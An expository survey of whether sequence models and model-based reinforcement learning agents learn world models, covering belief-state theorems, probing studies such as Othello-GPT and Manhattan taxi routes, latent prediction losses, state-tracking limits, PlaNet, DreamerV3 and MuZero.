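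A recurrent network could not get away with this. Its vector is all it carries forward, so if A and B produced the same vector, AC and BC would too. A transformer can, because attention lets it retrieve an earlier token when it needs one. (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, restore the guarantee by also training the model to predict its own next vector.)

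Training the model to predict several future tokens at once does not solve the problem in general. Hu and colleagues show this with four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S. But whichever letter comes first, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each position separately can therefore drop the first letter from its vector without making its predictions worse.

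The theorem proves only that some perfect predictors lack a compact belief state, and leaves open whether training tends to produce them. The transformer also still has the first letter in its store of past tokens, and an agent that runs the whole model each time it chooses an action can use that store. The lack of a compact state would matter more to a planner that has to roll one forward thousands of times without rereading the history.

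Predicting latent states does not guarantee a belief state. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that a language model whose latents collapsed could do no better than predict the overall frequencies of the tokens. Hong also constructs a perfect token predictor whose latent rollouts drift further from the true latent states at every step. This drift is less damaging, because the part that drifts never affects a predicted token.

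### Arguing from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) base their guarantee on what an agent can do instead of on its training loss. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy encodes a world model, however its developers designed and trained it.

The environment is assumed to be a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state directly and acts without randomness. It receives goals such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then press the switch and have the light come on at the next step", or a choice between several such goals. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n,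 the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

From the choices of such an agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals a hundred times as deep would lower this bound to about 0.0075. Even for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.22 at n = 101. But for a rare transition with P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. So the agent may know almost nothing about such a transition, a weakness that average prediction loss shares.

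An investigator can extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the investigator wants to know how often a robot's attempt to grip a cup succeeds. The robot's goal is to either press the left button and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or press the right button and then succeed more than k times. It has to choose a button before it starts. If the true probability is 0.7, the right button is the better choice for every k up to 69, and the left button is better from 70 onwards. The investigator tries different values of k and divides the value at which the robot switches buttons by 100 to estimate the probability. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, since the two bets are almost equally good near that point.

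The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals depend only on what happens right after the first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Its best choice is the same whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or with 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

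They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents on different amounts of experience from random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals, the same rate as in the bound.

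Richens and colleagues see the theorem as a reason to build agents with explicit models, since a general agent has to learn a model anyway. But the theorem is at least as useful to defenders of sequence models. It would also apply to an autoregressive agent that became competent at many multi-step goals, so the lack of a separate world model in the agent's design would not show that it had not learned one. However, the theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent might not use them to plan. The goals in the proof are also close to direct questions about these probabilities, so assuming that the agent is competent at them already assumes that it knows a good deal.

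The original theorem does not cover hidden states, which are central to premise 1. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that cannot see the state and may act at random, provided that δ is below one half. The proof is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because its goals still refer to hidden states and have no time limit. After choosing a button, the agent can therefore wander at random until it has made enough attempts, possibly without ever noticing that it has made them. Only the first choice depends on P. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not have to know the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

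Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids goals about hidden states by using tests like those of Littman and colleagues. The agent bets on whether a test will succeed, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. If the test succeeds with probability p, and m is the distance between p and one half, an agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has regret

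w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose an agent in the tiger game must bet on whether the next growl will come from the left. After one growl from the left, p is 0.745 and m is 0.245, so always betting wrongly would give a regret of 0.66. An agent that could not remember whether the single growl came from the left or the right would have to bet the same way in both cases, and its average regret would be 0.33. An agent with average regret below 0.33 must therefore remember which side the growl came from.

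But an agent needs to make only the distinctions that the bets test. "Left" is the better bet on the next growl whether left leads by one growl or by two, so an agent could confuse the two leads and still have no regret. A bet on whether the next four growls will all come from the left would separate them, but only narrowly, since the probability is 0.44 after a lead of one and 0.51 after a lead of two. The distinction matters much more when the agent plays for the reward. If it cannot tell the leads apart, it will either open a door too early, with an expected loss of 6.5, or lose reward by listening for growls it does not need.

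## What trained sequence models represent

Some trained sequence models represent the state of the system that produced their data, and their predictions depend on it. This is evidence against the stronger reading of premise 1, that such models generally have no usable state. But whether a model learns the state depends heavily on its training data, and a model that has learned it can still lose track of it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained on games, street maps and simulated physics, where they could compute the true state and look for it in the network.

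### A board inside a predictor of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played. A reader who wants to know which moves are legal must work out each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

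In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million records of random legal Othello games. Each square was represented by an arbitrary token, and the input did not indicate which squares are neighbours or even that there is a board. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

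They then used probes to look for the board in the network's internal vectors. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to read some fact from these vectors, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. At the network's best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network.

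A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe could work out the colours by itself from a network that merely passed the moves along. The comparison with an untrained network makes that explanation unlikely here. But a network might also compute the board and then predict moves without using it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) make this point in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they note that probing is correlational, not causal.

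To test whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves, Li and colleagues edited that board. They stopped the network partway through its computation, changed its vectors until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and let the network finish. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board and counted the mismatches. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have supplied the legal moves for those positions, so the network must have been applying something like the rules to its internal board.

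Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, and these were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. Nanda and colleagues found that this was because Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both sides, encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Adding a single direction to the vectors at each layer was enough to flip a disc, and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained on the wrong description of the state.

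The network's internal representation of the board does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, so the network seems to use both the representation and simpler rules.

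The Othello-GPT result extends to other architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned similar features of the board.

### Probabilities over hidden states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in the tiger problem the history leaves the state uncertain, so the agent needs a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether next-token training produces belief states.

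It might not, because two histories can call for the same next-token prediction but different belief states. In one of their examples, a process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the one after it will be 0. After 10, the next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has a three-in-four chance of being 1.

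The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each possible belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. As tokens arrive, Bayes' rule moves the belief around the triangle, and for this process the points it can reach form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its final-layer vectors, each of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which history, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not simply forced the vectors into a fractal.

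A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. For pairs of histories, Shai and colleagues compared the distance between the network's vectors with the distance between the correct belief states. The two matched closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between next-token probabilities matched the vector distances much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions between histories that it did not need for predicting the next token.

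The final layer, from which the network makes its prediction, did not contain all the beliefs, and the researchers recovered them only by joining the vectors from every layer. This fits the theorem of Hu and colleagues, under which even a perfect next-token predictor can lack a belief state in the vector it predicts from. The researchers read the vectors but did not edit them, so their results are weaker evidence than the Othello work that a network uses what it represents.

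### A map of Manhattan

A model can predict legal next tokens almost perfectly and still represent the state poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the game.

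The paper therefore introduces two tests that cover longer continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model captures the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a taxi's origin, its destination and then its moves, such as "north" or "south-east". They used three kinds of route: the shortest, the shortest after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. To imitate detours, they also replaced some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones.

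| Training routes | Legal next turns | Positions a probe identified | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

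The model trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but when each turn had a 1% chance of becoming a detour, only 69% of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. The map for the random-walk model contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors did not explain the flaws in the model's map.

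In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal vectors and reached a different diagnosis. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from these vectors whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. Given the vector for an intersection and a legal move, a linear map picked out the correct next intersection 89% of the time. The researchers also "teleported" the taxi when it was one move from its destination, by subtracting the vector for its intersection and adding the vector for another intersection from which a different move led to the destination. The model then made the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, and never did so without the edit.

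The model makes illegal turns because it sometimes represents the wrong location on this map. The vectors for thousands of intersections are packed into a small part of the network's 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, a wrong one can become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal only there. The signal drops sharply at points where a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go. Such points make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the points in the test that produced the strange map.

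When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position vector after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. In a second test, three-quarters of the turns could be replaced by the legal move that the model rated lowest, and the same correction raised success only from 63% to 72%. Confusion about position therefore explains many of the illegal turns, but the evidence that it also explains the fragility to detours is less complete.

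They also cast doubt on the compression score. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and could read the correct intersection from the model's internal vectors for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17 but had almost no effect on these readings. A low score can thus mean that the rest of the ride is difficult, rather than that the model has failed to recognise that both routes reached the same place. The same doubt applies to another result from Vafa and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they set but scored only 0.21 on compression.

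That defence does not apply to the two models trained on shortest routes. In one, only 13% of intersections passed the 90% accuracy test, and the linear map found the right next intersection 24% of the time. In the other, the figures were 17% and 12%. The high figures for their probes in the table are averages over positions, which can hide failures at places taxis seldom visit. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed their tests and one trained on random games did well. Experts encounter only a narrow range of situations, as in the records of expert tiger players, and much of the data people produce is similarly narrow.

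All the taxi models described so far learned by next-token prediction, so their results do not show that predicting observations caused the failures. A fair test would train models on the same routes with different losses.

### Adding a latent loss to a language model

Teoh and colleagues made nearly that comparison, with a method called Next-Latent Prediction. It keeps the ordinary transformer and its next-token loss. Beside it, the researchers train a small network that takes the transformer's final-layer vector hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, and predicts the transformer's next vector, hₜ₊₁. The small network can also feed on its own output, which gives predictions ĥₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₂ and so on, up to d steps ahead. The total loss is

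L = L_token + λ₁ L_latent + λ₂ L_KL

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two additions:

- L_token is the average of −log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ), the usual next-token loss.
- L_latent is the average distance between each predicted vector ĥₜ₊ᵢ and the transformer's actual vector hₜ₊ᵢ. The distance grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones.
- L_KL measures how much the token probabilities change when one computes them from ĥₜ₊ᵢ instead of hₜ₊ᵢ.

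The next-token loss helps keep the vectors from collapsing to a single value, because identical vectors would give identical token probabilities. As a further precaution, training treats the actual vectors as fixed targets, so it cannot reduce the latent loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. After training, the transformer can generate text without the small network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that hₜ is a belief state if the token probabilities are exactly right and the small network predicts every next vector exactly, because hₜ then suffices to generate the whole future. One can draw a token from hₜ, use the small network to find the next vector, and repeat, without looking back at the history. The proof requires predicting only one step ahead. The theorem rules out the loophole in the sequences ACA and BCB, because each vector now has to follow from the previous vector and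 the new token, as in a recurrent network. Like other guarantees for perfect predictors, it does not bound how far an imperfect model's hₜ can be from a belief state.

For the taxi test, the researchers trained their models on the random walks from Vafa and colleagues. They made six passes through the data instead of one because the models were still improving after the first. They included a multi-token model, which learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

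| Training | Legal next turns | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimensions of the vectors | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| Next token and next latent | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Beckmann and colleagues compared the latent loss with a loss for predicting several tokens, using smaller versions of the taxi model and their harsher detours. The latent loss gave the best or equal-best result on every measure. It made the street map easier to recover (95% of next intersections, against 82%), but success on detours was nearly the same (78.5%, against 77.5%). Predicting several tokens therefore worked about as well on detours, even though it predicts only observations.

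Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token prediction tends to pull together the vectors of histories that share a future, as a belief state requires, but does not constrain the steps in between. They trained a tiny linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because D also leads to E, the model also strengthened the link from A to D when it had to predict two steps ahead, even though that link never occurs in the data. Their remedy is again to compare predicted vectors with the network's own later vectors.

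Outside the street map, the benefits of Next-Latent Prediction vary. On a puzzle where the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, it raised accuracy from 33% to 55% when predicting one step ahead and to 59% when predicting eight. Multi-token prediction reached 57% with eight steps. The gain on ordinary language was small. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 58.82 to 59.21, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. They suggest that larger models might benefit more. The gain on text may also be smaller because the state behind a web page has no obvious limit, whereas Manhattan has a few thousand states that a short vector can summarise.

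### Orbits without gravity

A state that predicts well may still be the wrong one for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets with Newton's laws and trained a transformer on their positions. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, including those in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point, and the forces were badly wrong. A program that looked for the formula behind these forces found nonsensical laws of gravity, which differed between parts of the data.

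The experiment is an instance of a more general test. The researchers invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, for instance by giving every Othello position a random label of 0 or 1. They train the model on a few labelled histories and check how it labels the others. If the model relies on the state, it should give the same label to two histories that end in the same position. The test is meant to determine which of several readable descriptions a model relies on, which a probe cannot do. In Othello, the models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves rather than the whole board.

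The model may still represent the board despite that finding. Beckmann and colleagues found that in the taxi model, intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors, but almost every intersection can still be told apart. This grouping also helps the model avoid illegal turns, because when it mistakes one intersection for another with a similar vector, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other. With a little extra training, a model may learn to use such a grouping before it learns to use the finer distinctions.

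The orbit model had a more basic defect. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from data that they were close together, and it learned this only roughly. In its token vectors, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network without accurate distances has little chance of learning the law of gravity.

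Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the histories during training to make it robust to small errors. It predicted better than the version with tokens. Its representation depended on how much of the past it could use. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Johannes Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it represented the force, as Isaac Newton's theory does. The token and continuous versions were both trained to predict the next observation, so the original failure came from the choice of tokens and context rather than from predicting observations.

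The ellipse is also a valid description of an undisturbed planet's orbit, because the ellipse, the planet's position on it and the orbital period determine all its future positions. They are not enough when someone can change the orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer predicts where it will go, but the force law still does. The training data contained no engines, so nothing in them favoured learning the force law, which a pilot would need.

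### From action sequences to a planner's model

A planner needs both the present state and a rule for how each action changes it. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tested whether a transformer can learn both well enough for a standard planning program to use them. STRIPS is a long-established notation in which a state is a list of true facts, such as "block A is on block B". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For example, stacking A on B requires that the gripper is holding A and nothing is on B. Afterwards, A is on B and the gripper is empty.

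The researchers trained transformers on sequences of actions in five simple worlds, including stacked blocks, sliding tiles and parcel delivery. At each step, the network had to predict whether the action was possible. Special tokens gave the initial facts, and "test" tokens at the end were each possible only if a certain fact was true. After training, the researchers inserted test tokens at every point in the sequences to get the network's predicted state before and after each action. They used these predictions to infer each action's preconditions and effects. They counted a fact as a precondition if it held in at least 95% of the cases in which the action occurred.

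With standard transformers, the rules extracted from sequences of the length used in training let the planner solve 98% to 100% of new problems. On sequences two to four times as long, the same networks judged every step correctly in only 24% to 58% of cases, and the rules extracted from those sequences mostly failed. Modifying attention to favour the most recent relevant action almost removed the problem. Even the standard networks had therefore learned rules that were correct in general, but they could not apply them reliably to longer sequences.

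This is the most direct evidence that training on sequences can produce a model suitable for planning. But the training data was more helpful than ordinary text. Half the actions in the training sequences were impossible and labelled as such, whereas people seldom write down what could not have happened next. The test tokens also identified for the network which facts make up the state.

### Long sequences and written states

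Transformers are also limited in how long they can track a state, and no amount of data removes this limit. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each line of a text describes a rearrangement of them. Working out where every cup ends up requires combining all the rearrangements in order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses this task as a model for state tracking in general. With five or more objects, the task is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, which means that every other problem in the class can be converted into it.

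A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ is widely believed, but not proved, to be smaller than the class NC¹. If it is, no such transformer can track five cups through sequences of every length in a single pass.

The limit rises quickly with depth because a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements. The methods that Li, Guo and Andreas found in trained models resemble this scheme. For a large model with many layers, the theorem may therefore matter less than whether the model learns such a method during training.

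A model that carries a state forward can still have much the same limit as a transformer, depending on how much its state update can compute. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studies networks that update a running vector by simple linear rules, which makes them quick to train, and shows that common versions have this limit. With an update rule that depends on the input, a single layer learned to combine permutations, as a recurrent network does.

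Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track five objects through 12 rearrangements, then tested them on 36. The transformers failed, with or without the latent loss, and so did one trained on sequences of 36. But the small network that had learned to predict the transformer's next vector was right more than 95% of the time at length 36 when it started from the first vector and ran on its own. It applies one update per rearrangement, so a longer sequence only requires more steps. This is an advantage of a latent state with an explicit transition rule.

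A chain of thought helps partly because it can give a language model the same advantage. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every rearrangement, each new line depends only on the previous line and one rearrangement, which a network of fixed depth can handle. Each token it writes also triggers another pass through all the layers, so the number of steps in the computation grows with the length of the text.

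The written order is a state in the full sense because it predicts what follows as well as the entire history does. It also meets two of Alaswad and colleagues' requirements for a world model, an explicit state and a rule that updates it, though both consist of tokens. Reinforcement learning can improve what a model writes down because it rewards the model for recording facts that decide the final answer, even those that barely affect the next-token loss. The results on single-pass networks therefore set no firm limit on current reasoning models.

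How well a model can track a state by writing it down depends on the problem. Five letters can record the order of five cups, and a few lines can record the state of many games, proofs and programs. A crumpled shirt in a robot's gripper is much harder to describe in words, and a controller that has to act fifty times a second has little time to write. A written state can also be wrong, and every later line will then build on the mistake unless the model checks it against the original text. Even when the state is written down, the answer may not depend on it, just as a model may not use a state that a probe can decode. To test for this, researchers can change one entry in the state and see whether later answers change to match, as Li and colleagues did with Othello.

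## How model-based reinforcement learning learns its states

Othello-GPT learned to represent the board as a by-product of predicting moves. Model-based reinforcement learning builds a latent state into the model's design, along with a rule for how actions change it. In most problems the true states aren't available as training targets, so another signal has to determine what information the latent state keeps. Some algorithms train it to reconstruct the observation, while others train it to predict reward and value, or the next latent state. Still others have no separate latent state and predict the next frame as a sequence of tokens.

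The algorithms also differ in whether they use the model to plan or to train a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* with popularising the idea that an agent can learn a compressed model of its environment and train a controller inside it.

### Rebuilding the observation

PlaNet, the Deep Planning Network, learns to control simulated robots from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built it around a recurrent state-space model, which the first three Dreamer agents also use. It has five parts:

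- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)
- decoder: ôₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The latent state is the pair (hₜ, zₜ), where hₜ is the deterministic memory of a recurrent network and zₜ is a code sampled from a distribution. While the agent acts, it receives a new image at every step and gets zₜ from the encoder. A rollout has no images, so the dynamics predictor must produce zₜ from hₜ alone.

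Training minimises, at every step,

L = − log p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first two terms train the latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the dynamics predictor's distribution matches the encoder's and grows as the encoder's codes become harder to predict, so it penalizes recording unpredictable information. Suppose a sign in the background lights up at random half the time. Recording it adds log 2, about 0.69, to the loss at every step, and the encoder will learn to record it if doing so reduces the reconstruction term by more than that. The size of that reduction depends mostly on how many pixels the sign covers. The sign's relevance to the task affects the loss only through the reward, which is a single number, while the image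 consists of 12,288.

The state turned out to need both a random and a deterministic part. A purely random state has trouble retaining information for many steps, which matters in a task where a cart can roll out of the camera's view. With a purely deterministic state, the agent did not learn at all. Such a state cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes.

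PlaNet chooses each action by planning with the cross-entropy method instead of using a policy network. In each of ten rounds, it draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, adds up the predicted rewards along one rollout of each, and fits a new distribution to the best 100. It therefore predicts 120,000 latent states for each decision. Planning doesn't use the decoder, because the reward predictor needs only the latent state. After acting and receiving a new observation, PlaNet plans again. Its training data comes from five initial episodes of random actions, followed by episodes collected through planning. An agent trained only on data from random actions did worse on every task.

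The table gives scores on six simulated tasks. D4PG is a strong model-free method that also learns from images. The scores in the last column come from the same planner using the simulator instead of a learned model.

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | Planner with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 832 | 967 | 964 |
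| Run (cheetah) | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks with a hundredth of the experience. The last column shows that a perfect model would have added more than 120 points on the arm and finger tasks, so errors in the learned model were partly responsible for its lower scores there. But on the finger task, D4PG beat even the perfect-model planner by 160 points, a gap that no improvement in the latent state could have closed. A likely reason is that PlaNet looks only 12 steps ahead and has no value function to estimate later rewards.

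Dreamer keeps the state-space model and replaces the planner with a policy. The second version, as *MuDreamer* (2024) recounts, exchanged the bell-shaped random codes for categorical ones, which are sets of discrete symbols, and applied the agent to Atari games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third, DreamerV3. It splits the KL term in two:

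L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

- L_pred is the loss for rebuilding the observation and predicting the reward and whether the episode continues.
- L_dyn = max(1, KL[ q ‖ p ]), with q held fixed, so it trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's codes.
- L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ p ]), with p held fixed, so it trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

The encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by putting no information in them. The small weight on L_rep guards against this, and so does the maximum, which switches both terms off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

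DreamerV3 then trains two more networks, an actor and a critic, without using any images. It takes latent states from stored experience and rolls each one forward for up to 16 steps. At every step the actor chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The critic learns to estimate the return, the discounted total of future rewards. Its training targets combine the rewards predicted in the rollout with its own estimates for later states. The actor learns to make an action more likely if the return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

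DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, the first 16 steps contain less than 5% of the discounted total. The world model has to be accurate only over those steps, and the critic has to estimate the rewards that come later.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Because a reward might be 0.1 in one task and 1,000 in another, it predicts a compressed version of each number, sign(x) × log(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9. It outscored MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computing power, and on a set of three-dimensional mazes it did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents did after a billion.

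DreamerV3's best-known result is in the game Minecraft, where a player has to find or make a series of 12 items to obtain a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the task found diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human examples. That is about 58 days of continuous play, whereas an experienced person needs about 20 minutes to find one. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT, an earlier agent that learned from human play, needed 720 processors for nine days. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint) notes that the game was set to make breaking blocks easier, as in some earlier work, and reports that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction loss.

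### Predicting reward and value

MuZero has no decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari it reads the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a reward and a new latent state. The prediction function estimates the value of a latent state and gives each possible action a probability.

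To train all three, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its beginning, and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions actually taken. The loss adds up the errors in three predictions at each step k, plus a small penalty on large weights:

L = Σ ( error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities )

MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and move probabilities. The reward target is the reward that followed. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari the next ten rewards plus an estimate of later rewards. The target for the move probabilities comes from MuZero's own search. No term in the loss compares the latent state with anything, so the state can take whatever form makes these predictions accurate.

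The search builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the present latent state. In each of 800 simulations (50 in Atari), it follows promising moves down the tree until it comes to one it has not tried. It calls the dynamics function once to add a new latent state there, estimates that state's value, and uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. At each branch it picks the move with the highest score, which is approximately

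Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average value, P(a) its probability from the prediction function, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, and N the total number of tries for all moves at that branch. Suppose N is 36. A move with an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.2 and 30 tries scores 0.65. A move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 5 tries scores 0.88, so the search tries it next. After the last simulation, MuZero favours the moves it tried most often. Those counts also become the training target for the move probabilities, so the network learns to predict which moves the search will try most.

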